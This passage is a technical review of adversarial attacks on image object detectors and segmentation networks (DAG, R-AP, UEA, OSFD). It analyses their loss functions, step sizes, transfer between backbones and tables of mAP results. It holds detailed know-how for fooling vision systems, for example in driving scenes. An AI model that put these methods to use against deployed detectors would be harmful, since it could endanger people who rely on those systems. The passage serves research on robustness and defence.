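DAG's perturbations transfer better to a detector when they are generated on a segmentation network with the same backbone than when they are generated on another detector with a different backbone. This is some of the paper's best evidence that DAG mostly disturbs the backbone's features, even though its loss contains only the final class scores.

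Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) found much the same in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, using newer networks and a stronger attack. They used 1,000 driving photographs and let each colour value change by up to 16 levels. Perturbations generated from a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone cut the accuracy of Mask R-CNN, which outlines each object, from 19.8 to 1.5 mAP with the same backbone. The same perturbations cut a Faster R-CNN with Swin-T, a transformer backbone, only from 31.8 to 17.0 mAP. The second network still lost nearly half of its accuracy, so a different backbone gives only partial protection at this attack strength.

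### The orthogonality hypothesis

To explain the weak transfer between architectures, Xie and colleagues suggest that different architectures yield "roughly *orthogonal*" perturbations. By this they mean that a perturbation r_A, computed on network A, hardly changes the scores of network B. For small perturbations, the score f_B changes approximately as follows:

f_B(x + r_A) ≈ f_B(x) + ∇f_B · r_A

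The last term is the product of the length of B's gradient, the length of r_A and the cosine of the angle between them. If they are at right angles, the cosine is zero and the score doesn't change. If r_B likewise has no effect on A, an attacker can add both perturbations to one image and fool both networks, because each perturbation affects only the network it was made for.

The prediction holds well on the networks used to compute the perturbations, although Xie and colleagues didn't measure any angles. The sum of the ZFNet and VGG-16 perturbations from the 2007 detectors reduces the ZFNet detector to 3.98% mAP, compared with 3.61% under its own perturbation alone. The VGG-16 detector falls to 7.00% under the sum and 5.92% under its own perturbation.

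*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) had already measured the angles between the gradients of five ImageNet classifiers and found cosines close to zero. Untargeted perturbations still transferred well, leaving the other networks with at most 39% accuracy on images that they had all classified correctly. Near-orthogonal gradients therefore don't rule out transfer.

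One likely reason is the small size of DAG's perturbations. They change colour values by a root mean square of 0.2 to 0.4 levels on the four detectors, compared with about 23 levels for the perturbations of Liu, Chen and colleagues. If the cosine is 0.02 rather than exactly zero, a perturbation has a fiftieth of its full effect on the second network, and an attacker can compensate by making it fifty times larger. This is only a rough guide, because the linear approximation breaks down well before that point. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that perturbations under 2 levels fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly. DAG's perturbations are in this range because it stops as soon as it succeeds on its own network.

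The angle does matter when the size is fixed. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes pairs of small digit-recognition networks trained to have either parallel or perpendicular gradients. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones.

### Adding perturbations together

The more interesting test is whether a sum also works on a network that played no part in computing it. Strictly, the hypothesis predicts that it won't. If r_A and r_B are both orthogonal to the gradient of a third network, so is their sum. In fact, the sums do more damage to R-FCN with ResNet-101 than any of their parts:

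| Test images | Perturbation | mAP (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,952 | None | 78.06 | – |
| 4,952 | ZFNet detector | 74.68 | 3.38 |
| 4,952 | VGG-16 detector | 72.78 | 5.28 |
| 4,952 | Sum of these two | 67.25 | 10.81 |
| 110 | None | 80.20 | – |
| 110 | ZFNet detector | 76.00 | 4.20 |
| 110 | VGG-16 detector | 74.50 | 5.70 |
| 110 | AlexNet segmentation network | 77.09 | 3.11 |
| 110 | VGG-16 segmentation network | 73.86 | 6.34 |
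| 110 | Sum of these four | 64.52 | 15.68 |

The detectors in the upper half had the larger training set, and those in the lower half had only VOC 2007.

Xie and colleagues write that the combined drop roughly equals the sum of the separate drops. The combined drop is larger than the sum for the pair (10.81 points against 8.66) and smaller for the four (15.68 against 19.35). It can exceed the sum because a detection stays correct until the true class loses its whole lead over the other classes. If the lead is 1.0 and each perturbation reduces it by 0.6, neither changes the label alone, but the two together do.

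So the perturbations can't be quite orthogonal to R-FCN's gradients. Each must push slightly in a harmful direction, and the pushes add up.

The sum of four perturbations is also larger than any of its parts. It measures 0.0040 on the perceptibility scale from the previous section, or about one brightness level per pixel, while the parts measure between 0.0015 and 0.0029. Perpendicular perturbations of those sizes would add up to about 0.0048 by Pythagoras's theorem, and parallel ones to 0.0094. The reported value is much closer to the perpendicular case, and the match needn't be exact because the separate sizes are averages over other images. This modestly supports the hypothesis, though unrelated noise patterns would also be nearly perpendicular.

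To check that the extra size alone wasn't responsible for the gain, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the sum of the two perturbations, and R-FCN still had 77.71% mAP. But they didn't compare the sum with a single perturbation enlarged to the same size, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from combining different networks and how much from the larger size.

### The black-box claim

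R-FCN keeps 86% of its accuracy under the sum of two perturbations and 80% under the sum of four, while a white-box attack leaves a detector with less than a tenth of its accuracy. These figures support a weaker claim than that of Xie and colleagues, who call adding perturbations "an effective method" of black-box attack.

The stronger of these results also comes from only 110 images, the ones left after excluding R-FCN's training data. That is five or six images for each of the 20 classes, if each image shows one class. Each class counts for a twentieth of mAP, so a 40-point change in one rare class moves mAP by 2 points. A drop of nearly 16 points is probably real, but smaller differences on this set mean little, such as the change from 64.52% to 65.23% from leaving out the AlexNet perturbation. The result for two perturbations uses 45 times as many images and deserves more weight.

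The test was also fairly easy for a black-box attack. R-FCN is a two-stage detector with the same 20 classes, and it was trained on the same PASCAL VOC collections as the detectors used to generate the perturbations. The results show that some of the damage transfers to an unknown detector, but they don't establish that an attacker could rely on it.

A better method already existed for classifiers. Liu, Chen and colleagues attacked four networks jointly, summing the networks' updates at every step instead of adding finished perturbations at the end. The held-out fifth network then classified at most 6% of the images correctly. Their perturbations, at about 17 levels, were again far larger than DAG's.

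### What later work found

Later attacks transfer much better, partly because they use larger perturbations and don't stop at the first success. In *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) allowed changes of nearly 8 levels and ran 1,000 steps on an FCN with VGG-16. This cut the mean IoU of a DeepLab network with ResNet-50 from 78.17% to 31.95%. Randomly resizing both the image and the map of correct labels at every step lowered it to 9.69%. Resizing helps because segmentation networks differ in the scales at which they recognise objects.

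*A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (Liang and Pun, 2026) extends this idea to detectors. At each step, a transformation-based attack makes several randomly altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or by cutting it into blocks and shuffling them. It averages the gradients over the copies to keep the perturbation from depending too closely on one network. The method works well on classifiers, where a shuffled photograph of a dog still has the label "dog". A detection label also includes a position, so if the dog moves to the top left corner and its box stays at the bottom right, the attack computes its gradient for the wrong place.

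The remedy is to move the labels with the image. Liang and Pun recalculate the corners of every box after each transformation, and split a box if the edge of a block cuts through it. They tested this on 5,000 COCO images, with 10 steps and a limit of 10 levels per colour value. These are the results for one such attack, SIA, with perturbations computed on the small single-shot detector YOLOv5-s:

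| Attacked detector | Clean mAP (%) | Labels left in place | Labels moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 33.70 | 10.73 | 1.31 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 35.33 | 10.86 | 1.49 |
| SSD, VGG-16 | 24.92 | 17.23 | 10.59 |
| YOLOv12-l | 50.85 | 16.11 | 3.10 |

Across the nine detectors other than YOLOv5-s, mean mAP falls from 40.3% to 13.4% when the labels are left in place and to 3.2% when they are moved. Faster R-CNN does about as badly here as it did under DAG's white-box attack, even though the attacker used a detector with a different design and backbone. The weak transfer that Xie and colleagues found therefore seems to come more from DAG's small perturbations than from a general barrier between architectures.

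The experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of transformation, because Liang and Pun report no detection attack of equal strength without transformations. They do report one for segmentation, where transforming the image without moving the labels to match can make the attack weaker than using no transformation. On street scenes, SegPGD, which uses no transformations, left networks with an average mean IoU of 31.73%. An attack that shuffles image blocks left 39.96% when the labels stayed in place and 10.14% when they moved with the blocks. These averages include the network that supplied the gradients.

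*Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) also improved how attacks combine networks. It attacked Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 jointly to make them label a chosen object as a different one. YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times larger, so Faster R-CNN had little effect on a plain sum of the two. Dividing each loss by its current value, so that both counted equally, raised success on the unseen detector RetinaNet from 11.6% to 30.9%. Adjusting the weights with up to five queries to RetinaNet raised it to 53.2%. These targeted attacks hardly transferred to a segmentation network, but adding segmentation networks to the ensemble produced single images that fooled both detectors and segmentation networks.

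Transfer still depends on the type of attack and the target. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports that adversarial patches (visible, printable patterns) computed on YOLO detectors succeeded on Faster R-CNN only 4% to 30% of the time. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes transfer from convolutional to transformer-based detectors as poor, although Liang and Pun's aligned attack cut the mAP of RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 51.90% to 5.73%.

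## Attacks on the region proposal network

A perturbation might transfer better if it attacked a component that many detectors share. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) targets the region proposal network (RPN), the first stage of Faster R-CNN, with an attack called Robust Adversarial Perturbation (R-AP).

### The case for attacking proposals

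The second stage of a two-stage detector can only classify the boxes it receives. If no proposal covers the dog in a photograph, the detector will miss it, however good its classifier is. The DAG attack of Xie and colleagues leaves the proposals in place and corrupts their labels, whereas R-AP is designed to keep good proposals from reaching the second stage.

R-AP requires access only to the backbone and the RPN, whereas DAG requires the whole detector because its loss includes the final class scores. Other two-stage detectors, such as R-FCN, also use an RPN, as do many networks for instance segmentation, which outline each object as well as naming it. Li and colleagues argue that all these models rely on a few standard RPNs, so an attacker who breaks the RPN degrades them all without knowing how their later stages work.

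Faster R-CNN performs well even with randomly chosen proposals if it gets enough of them, so R-AP has to lower the rank of nearly all the good boxes or move them off their objects.

### The two losses

R-AP attacks only positive proposals, those whose IoU with some real object is above 0.1 and whose confidence is above 0.4. The confidence is the RPN's objectness score, so the attacker needs to know the objects' locations but not their classes.

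The label loss lowers the confidence of the positive proposals:

L_label = Σⱼ zⱼ log(sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the confidence of proposal j, and zⱼ is 1 if the proposal is positive and 0 otherwise. The logarithm falls as the confidence falls, so minimising the loss lowers the network's confidence that the boxes contain objects. A proposal whose confidence drops below 0.4 no longer contributes to the loss, much as a misclassified proposal leaves DAG's active set.

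The shape loss attacks the four offsets that fit each anchor to its object:

L_shape = Σⱼ zⱼ [ (Δxⱼ − τ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ)² + (Δwⱼ − τ)² + (Δhⱼ − τ)² ]

Li and colleagues set the target τ to 100,000 for all four box offsets. Faster R-CNN usually measures horizontal offsets in anchor widths, so an offset of that size would move a box by 100,000 times the width of its anchor. The attack can't get close to this target, which only sets the direction in which the offsets are pushed. The attack aims to make the box inaccurate even when the RPN still correctly classifies it as containing an object.

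### The update and the stopping conditions

At each step, R-AP computes the gradient g of the summed losses with respect to the pixels, rescales it to an L2 length of 30, and subtracts it from the image:

x ← clip( x − 30 · g / ‖g‖₂ )

The loop ends when one of three things happens:

1. It has run for 210 steps.
2. No positive proposals remain.
3. The image quality drops below 30 decibels.

The quality measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 20 · log₁₀(255/r) for a root-mean-square change of r brightness levels, so smaller changes give higher values. Li and colleagues chose a limit of 30 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8 levels, because lossy image compression typically gives between 30 and 50 dB. DAG's changes of 0.2 to 0.4 levels would give roughly 56 to 62 dB.

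In the experiments, every run continued to step 210. The quality limit could hardly have stopped one earlier, because 210 steps of length 30 add up to at most 6,300. A 640 by 480 colour image has 921,600 colour values, so the typical change to each is at most 6.6 levels, which corresponds to a PSNR of about 32 dB.

More surprisingly, no run ended for lack of positive proposals. Taken literally, this means the RPN was still producing at least one on every image almost to the end of the run. DAG, by contrast, nearly always succeeded against every proposal on its list. The figures below show that R-AP can greatly reduce accuracy without removing every positive proposal.

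### Which loss does the work

R-AP adds the two losses without weights, as does Chow and colleagues' restatement of the formula, so the relative size of the two gradients matters. The calculation below uses the published formula, and nobody has measured the result on R-AP itself.

Suppose a positive proposal has a confidence s of 0.8 and a horizontal offset of 0.25. The RPN gets the confidence by passing a raw score through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The slope of log(s) with respect to the raw score is 1 − s, or 0.2. The slope of the shape loss with respect to the offset is 2 × (0.25 − 100,000), or about −200,000. This is about a million times larger in magnitude, and the other three offsets add to the shape loss's gradient. The label loss could have a comparable gradient with respect to the pixels only if they affected the raw score about a million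 times more strongly than they affect the offsets, which is implausible because the RPN computes both from the same features.

The rescaling removes the huge constant's effect on the step size, but not on the direction. The shape loss has nearly the same slope with respect to all four offsets of every positive proposal, so R-AP as printed amounts to raising all the offsets together, which moves the boxes right and down and enlarges them. The label loss contributes almost nothing, although confidence may fall anyway because the perturbation distorts features that the objectness score also uses.

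Li and colleagues didn't test the losses separately, so their results neither confirm nor refute this. Nguyen and colleagues list R-AP's code as public, and the code may scale the terms differently from the formula. The R-AP paper illustrates both kinds of failure. In one illustration the detector misses a person, and in another it names the object correctly but distorts its box.

The same group later tested the losses separately in *TransRPN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021), after changing the shape loss to exp(−S), where S is the sum of squared differences between the predicted and true offsets. This loss lies between 0 and 1, and its slope shrinks quickly as the predicted boxes move away from the true ones. At S = 10, the exponential factor is below 0.00005. In an unweighted sum, the label loss should now dominate rather than the shape loss.

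The results fit that prediction. The table shows mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on 1,000 COCO images. The perturbations were computed on an RPN with a VGG16 backbone and change each colour value by at most 15 levels.

| Loss | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 (%) | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 (%) | SSD, VGG16 (%) | YOLOv3, MobileNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47 | 58 | 41 | 40 |
| Label loss | 2 | 36 | 34 | 34 |
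| Shape loss | 2 | 22 | 29 | 27 |
| Both | 2 | 36 | 34 | 34 |

Adding the shape loss to the label loss changes none of these figures, although the shape loss transfers better when used alone. Its tiny gradient doesn't weaken the attack when it is used alone, because the attack takes signed steps whose size doesn't depend on the gradient's magnitude. To get both effects, an attacker would have to balance the two losses, for example by dividing each by its current value, as Cai and colleagues did for their ensembles.

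### Results on detectors

Li and colleagues tested R-AP on 3,000 random images from the COCO 2014 validation set. They extracted RPNs from five Faster R-CNN detectors with different backbones, and computed a perturbation on each. The sixth detector, R-FCN, supplied no perturbations, so it is the black-box test. These are the mAP scores in per cent at an IoU of 0.5:

| Perturbation from the RPN with | VGG16 | MobileNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | R-FCN |
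|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 64.8 | 60.1 |
| VGG16 | 5.1 | 34.8 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 55.5 | 54.5 |
| MobileNet | 56.8 | 11.0 | 56.7 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.8 | 39.5 | 10.5 | 52.8 | 55.9 | 53.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.8 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 16.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 55.0 | 41.8 | 49.8 | 53.6 | 17.3 | 54.4 |
| All five, summed and halved | 37.5 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 47.0 |

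Gaussian noise lowered the scores by less than one point. R-AP left each detector with 9% to 27% of its accuracy when the perturbation came from the detector's own RPN, and the deepest networks were the most resistant.

The combined perturbation follows Xie and colleagues' idea of adding perturbations from several networks. On R-FCN it beats the best single perturbation by 5 points. It is much weaker than a detector's own perturbation, partly because it contains that perturbation at only half strength. Halving the sum also limits its size. If the five perturbations were equally long and perpendicular, half their sum would be only 12% longer than one of them. Li and colleagues also plotted mAP against PSNR, and the combined perturbation again gave the best results on R-FCN. This plot is better evidence for combining networks than DAG's experiments because it compares perturbations of equal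 size.

Even so, attacking the RPN hasn't clearly solved the transfer problem. R-FCN keeps 78% of its accuracy, compared with 80% under the sum of four DAG perturbations, which were tested on a different dataset and changed the image far less.

### Results on instance segmentation

Li and colleagues also applied the perturbations to two instance segmentation networks, FCIS and Mask R-CNN, which both use boxes from an RPN to predict object masks. They generated the perturbations without access to either network, and the attack's losses contain no term for the masks.

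| Perturbation | FCIS, mAP at IoU 0.5 / 0.7 (%) | Mask R-CNN, mAP at IoU 0.5 / 0.7 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 / 45.8 | 60.3 / 45.6 |
| ResNet-101 RPN, the best single one | 50.8 / 36.1 | 51.0 / 37.8 |
| All five, summed and halved | 45.9 / 32.6 | 43.6 / 31.8 |

The combined perturbation reduces accuracy at the looser threshold by about a quarter, slightly more than on R-FCN. The attack therefore also harms performance on a task it did not model, but most objects still get an acceptable outline.

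### How universal the attack is

Li and colleagues write that R-AP "universally" degrades proposal-based models, meaning that one method aimed at one component affects many networks. It affected all eight networks they tested, but by very different amounts. When the perturbation came from an RPN with a different backbone, the five Faster R-CNN detectors kept 74% to 96% of their accuracy.

Detectors that use the same standard RPN share its design, but each trains its own weights on top of its own backbone, so they have less in common than the argument about a few standard RPNs assumes. An attacker has to send the gradient back through the backbone to reach the pixels, so the perturbation depends on the backbone as much as DAG's does. The best single result on R-FCN came from the ResNet-101 RPN, which would make sense if this R-FCN had the same backbone as the one Xie and colleagues attacked.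 A useful test would have been to attack a detector with the same backbone but different training data, the case in which DAG transferred best.

It's also unclear how much of the damage comes from the proposals. The second stage uses the same feature map as the RPN, so a perturbation that distorts the map can disrupt classification even where a good proposal remains. To separate the two effects, one could give the second stage the proposals from the perturbed image and the features from the clean one, then do the reverse. The white-box results show that an attack through the RPN breaks the detector, but without such a test they don't establish that missing proposals are the cause.

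*TransRPN* gives some evidence that the backbone's features matter for transfer. Li and colleagues argue that attacks using the label and shape losses transfer poorly because they overfit to one RPN's final outputs. When they dropped both losses and attacked the backbone's intermediate features instead, the perturbation generated on the VGG16 RPN reduced the ResNet-50 detector's mAP to 2%, compared with 36% using the label loss.

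R-AP computes a new perturbation for every image, so it isn't universal in the stricter sense of using one perturbation for almost any image. *G-UAP* (2019) describes an attack on the RPN that is universal in this sense. The attack trains one perturbation to make the RPN classify objects as background, and it doesn't assign a wrong label to each proposal or require the number of objects in an image. The paper reports that the attack works on three detectors and two datasets, and that the perturbation transfers between models.

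### Later losses on the proposals

Within a year of introducing R-AP, the same group dropped the constant target. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2019), Li, Bian and colleagues instead push the offsets away from their true values. They write that this "should be more effective", but they didn't compare the two versions.

Their attack makes faint, hard-to-see changes only to small patches of background. It works because each output of the RPN depends on an area of the image larger than the object. The attack places three patches near each group of objects, where the gradient is strongest, and then enlarges them. It also adds a third loss, which raises the confidence of boxes on empty background. These false proposals can then outrank the real ones and replace them among the boxes passed to the second stage.

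Patches made with all three losses cut the VGG16 Faster R-CNN from 62.4% to 41.9% mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on 2,000 COCO images. The false-proposal loss and the label loss, each used alone, both cut it to 50.7%. The patches transferred very weakly to the ResNet-50 detector, lowering its mAP only from 64.7% to 61.6%.

In these experiments, the label loss did more damage than the shape loss on four of the five Faster R-CNN detectors at an IoU threshold of 0.5. At 0.7, the shape loss did more damage on all five. For example, the ResNet-152 detector fell from 60.0% to 27.2% with the shape loss and to 30.1% with the label loss. One would expect this if many boxes moved just far enough to fail the stricter test.

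Li, Bian and colleagues add that the shape loss works less well on two-stage detectors than on single-shot ones, because the second stage adjusts the boxes again and can repair some of the damage. This explanation is plausible, but their figures barely support it. At the 0.5 threshold, the shape loss removes an average of 29% of accuracy on the five two-stage detectors and 30% on the eight single-shot ones, even though the attacks on the two-stage detectors had a stricter quality limit.

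Physical attacks also use the RPN loss. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) combines a score term with a box-shifting term, but doesn't square the distance to the target offsets, so distant offsets can't outweigh the score term as they do in R-AP.

Detectors use context, such as the road around a car, to recognise objects. Zhang, Zhou and Li attacked this context in *Contextual Adversarial Attacks For Object Detection* (2020). According to Nguyen and colleagues, their attack, CAP, lowers the object scores and raises the background scores of the region around a proposal. Nguyen and colleagues list CAP with R-AP and G-UAP as the attacks that target region proposals.

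CAP doesn't need the true boxes, which R-AP uses to pick its positive proposals. Zhang, Zhou and Li report that it reduces both mAP and recall to almost zero on PASCAL VOC and COCO. The fall in recall means that the detector finds hardly any of the real objects, which a fall in mAP alone wouldn't establish. The attack also works on weakly supervised detectors, which learn from image labels without boxes.

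CAP's transferability to other models is less certain. Winter and colleagues describe it as highly transferable. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as black-box if its perturbations transfer well to a different kind of detector, but they list CAP only as white-box.

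## Attacks on the features that detectors share

DAG, R-AP and CAP take their gradients from proposals, which single-shot detectors such as SSD don't have. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), which attacks the backbone, a component that proposal-based and single-shot detectors share. UEA also replaces the step-by-step search for a perturbation with a trained network that produces one in a single pass.

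### Two complaints about DAG

DAG's perturbations barely affect SSD. Wei and colleagues generated them on a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone and applied them to SSD300, which takes 300 by 300 pixel images. SSD300's mAP fell only from 68% to 64%. *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* (2021) also reports very poor transfer from DAG to SSD300.

The other complaint is that DAG is too slow for video. It took 9.3 seconds per image in Wei and colleagues' tests. Video detectors usually run an image detector on selected key frames and carry the boxes over to the frames in between, so a reliable attack has to alter every frame, or at least many key frames. At that speed, DAG would need about 39 minutes to alter all 250 frames of a ten-second clip at 25 frames per second.

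Wei and colleagues attribute DAG's slowness to the 150 to 200 steps that they say it often needs. Those numbers are the limits that Xie and colleagues set, and DAG averaged fewer than 50 steps on their detectors. The complaint that DAG is slow still holds, because the 9.3 seconds was measured.

### What Faster R-CNN and SSD have in common

Both detectors can use VGG16 as their backbone, so an attack that ruins VGG16's features should harm both. Any change in the features that flips the final class scores satisfies DAG's objective. UEA adds a loss on the features themselves.

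The two detectors' backbones have the same design but different weights. Wei and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC 2007 and SSD300 on the 2007 and 2012 data together. If they followed the usual practice, both backbones started from the same ImageNet weights and diverged during training. Transfer therefore depends on the features staying similar enough, and Chow and colleagues later found that a shared VGG16 backbone doesn't guarantee it.

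### The generator and its losses

UEA trains a generator, a network that takes a photograph and outputs the attacked version. The design comes from AdvGAN, an attack on classifiers that *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced. A second network, the discriminator, receives clean and attacked images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to make attacked images that pass for clean ones. The full loss has four terms:

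L = L_GAN + 0.05 · L_sim + L_class + L_feat

- **L_GAN** is log D(I) + log(1 − D(G(I))), averaged over the training images. G(I) is the attacked version of image I, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is clean. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this term and the generator to lower it.
- **L_sim** is the Euclidean distance between the clean image and the attacked one.
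- **L_class** is DAG's loss, summed over the proposals to which the RPN gives a score of at least 0.7.
- **L_feat** is the new feature loss.

The class loss differs slightly from DAG's. Each proposal gets its own random wrong label, whereas DAG gives the same wrong label to all objects of one class in an image. The published formula also has no active set, so a proposal that the detector already misclassifies still contributes to the loss.

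The loss sets no hard limit on the size of the perturbation. Its similarity term discourages large changes, but the generator can still make them if they lower the other terms by more than they raise this one.

### The feature loss

The feature loss pulls the backbone's features towards a random pattern:

L_feat = Σₘ εₘ ‖Aₘ ∘ (Xₘ − Rₘ)‖₂

Xₘ is the feature map that layer m of VGG16 computes from the attacked image. Rₘ is a map of random numbers that stays fixed throughout training. Aₘ holds an attention weight for each position, and ∘ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. Wei and colleagues use two layers, conv3-3 and conv4-2, with weights εₘ of 0.0001 and 0.0002. Both come before the layers that the detectors use for their predictions. SSD takes its finest feature map from conv4-3, the next layer, and Faster R-CNN takes its map from the end of the fifth block.

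If the loss reached zero, the backbone would produce the same features for every object, and later layers could not distinguish a dog from a car. In practice, the generator only has to move the features part of the way toward that point for the attack to succeed.

The term can be significant even though its weights εₘ are tiny. For a 300 × 300 pixel image, the conv3-3 map has 75 × 75 × 256, or 1.44 million, values. If each differed from its target by 10, the norm would be 12,000 before the attention weights were applied, and an εₘ of 0.0001 would reduce it to 1.2.

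The attention weight concentrates the attack on objects. For each pixel, UEA adds up the scores of the proposals that cover it and divides by the total number of proposals. Suppose four proposals have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. A pixel on a dog that lies inside the first three gets (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/4 = 0.575. A pixel of grass that lies only inside the last one gets 0.3/4 = 0.075. Because the norm squares every entry, the same mismatch counts about 59 times as much on the dog as on the grass. UEA computes these weights from the 300 highest-scoring proposals and rescales the map to the size of each feature layer.

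### Training and running the attack

During training, each photograph passes through the generator, and the result goes to the discriminator and to Faster R-CNN. The gradient of the losses passes back through Faster R-CNN to update the generator's weights. Wei and colleagues obtained their best generator after six passes over the 5,011 training images of PASCAL VOC 2007. SSD is not used in training, so the attack on it is a black-box attack.

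To attack a new image, the attacker runs only the generator and no longer needs Faster R-CNN, its proposals or the true labels. DAG needs all three for every image.

### Results on PASCAL VOC

Wei and colleagues compared the two attacks on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, mAP (%) | SSD300, mAP (%) | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 68 | – |
| DAG | 5 | 64 | 9.3 |
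| UEA | 5 | 20 | 0.01 |

UEA is as effective as DAG against the detector used to compute the gradients, but it lowers SSD300's accuracy by 48 points, compared with 4 for DAG.

The 0.01-second figure excludes the generator's training, but UEA is probably still faster overall. DAG would need nearly 13 hours for the whole test set, and UEA less than a minute. UEA's training makes six passes over the training set, or about 30,000 images, so UEA would be slower overall on this test set only if training took more than about 1.5 seconds per image. Training time matters even less for longer videos or larger collections.

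The SSD300 column is harder to interpret, because one attack may use larger perturbations than the other, and larger perturbations transfer better. Wei and colleagues compared the visibility of the perturbations only by eye, on four images, and judged UEA's imperceptible and some of DAG's "very obvious". In an independent test, Chow and colleagues found that UEA distorted images much more than DAG did. Larger perturbations may therefore explain some of UEA's advantage on SSD300.

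### What the feature loss adds

Wei and colleagues also trained a generator without the feature loss. This generator worked well on Faster R-CNN but had only a limited effect on SSD300. Adding the feature loss made the attack on SSD300 much stronger and left the result on Faster R-CNN about the same. The feature loss therefore apparently explains why the attack transfers to SSD300. Replacing DAG's search with a generator doesn't explain it.

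The comparison doesn't show how the feature loss helps, since the loss could simply lead the generator to make larger changes. Wei and colleagues don't report the size of the perturbations with and without the feature loss. They also didn't train a generator on the feature loss alone, so it's unclear whether DAG's class loss is still useful.

Example images from Wei and colleagues suggest that UEA and DAG break Faster R-CNN in different ways. The detector found nothing in any of the five images under UEA, while under DAG it found nothing in two and gave wrong labels in the other three. Wei and colleagues explain that the distorted features keep the RPN from producing usable proposals. If so, UEA has the effect on the RPN that R-AP was designed to have, but without using a loss on objectness or box offsets. Five examples are too few to establish this, but it is plausible because the RPN relies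 on the shared feature map.

### Results on video

For video, Wei and colleagues trained both detectors on ImageNet VID, a collection of clips showing 30 kinds of object, and ran them on every frame of the test clips. UEA cut Faster R-CNN from 43% to 3% mAP and SSD300 from 50% to 6%. SSD300 lost 88% of its mAP, compared with 71% on still images.

The attack took 0.3 seconds per video frame, 30 times as long as for a still image, and Wei and colleagues don't explain the difference. The ten-second clip would take 75 seconds instead of DAG's 39 minutes, a large improvement for an attacker who edits recorded video. A live stream at 25 frames per second allows only 0.04 seconds per frame, so the attack could keep up only at the speed reported for still images.

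Wei and colleagues argue that if the attack defeats a detector that examines every frame, it will also defeat the faster methods that examine only key frames. They didn't test it on methods that copy boxes from one frame to the next, or on detectors that combine features from neighbouring frames. The argument is plausible for the first kind, since an object missed in a key frame then stays missing. It's less certain for the second, because UEA treats each frame separately and combining frames might average out part of the distortion.

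### Suppressing an object's own features

UEA's results cover one pair of detectors with the same backbone. Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, criticise that narrow test and argue that UEA takes too little account of what a detector's features look like. Their own attack, OSFD, drops the generator, the class loss and the random target. It goes back to computing a perturbation for each image, in 200 steps, and uses only the backbone's features:

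L = Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ ( Fᵢⱼ(T(x′)) − k · Fᵢⱼ(x) )²

Fᵢⱼ is the j-th of the Nᵢ feature values at stage i of the backbone, x is the clean image, and x′ is the attacked image. T is a random transformation, and k is 3. The attack increases this loss, which moves the features away from three times their clean values.

Suppose a feature on the dog has a clean value of 10. Three times that is 30, and the current value is below 30, so the attack pushes the feature down to increase the distance between them. It also pushes down a background feature with a value of 0.1, but the gradient there is a hundred times smaller. Because a detector's features are normally strongest where the objects are, the attack concentrates on objects even though it doesn't use proposal scores.

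The transformation rotates the attacked image by up to 7 degrees or resizes it slightly, and then blurs it. This can move the edge of the dog to a position where the clean image had a feature value of almost 0. If the value there is now 4, it is more than three times the clean value, so the attack increases it. Over many random rotations, this process weakens the features on the object and strengthens those around it. In Ding and colleagues' illustrations, the attacked detector misses the original object and reports many false boxes nearby.

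They tested OSFD on 2,000 PASCAL VOC images, changing each colour value by at most 5 levels. The table gives mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, for perturbations generated on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone. The comparison is TOG, an attack by Chow and colleagues that raises the detector's own training loss and so depends on the detector's outputs.

| Attacked detector | Backbone | No attack (%) | TOG (%) | OSFD, same transformation as TOG (%) | OSFD, own transformations (%) |
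|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 58.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 62.3 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 52.1 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin Transformer | 65.6 | 25.4 | 13.2 | 7.7 |
| YOLOX | CSPDarknet | 71.7 | 33.6 | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| Mean of all seven black-box detectors | | 62.2 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 3.9 |

With the same random transformation and the same limit on perturbation size, OSFD's loss leaves detectors with less than half the accuracy that TOG's loss does. This is better evidence for attacking features than UEA's comparison with DAG, where the perturbation sizes differed.

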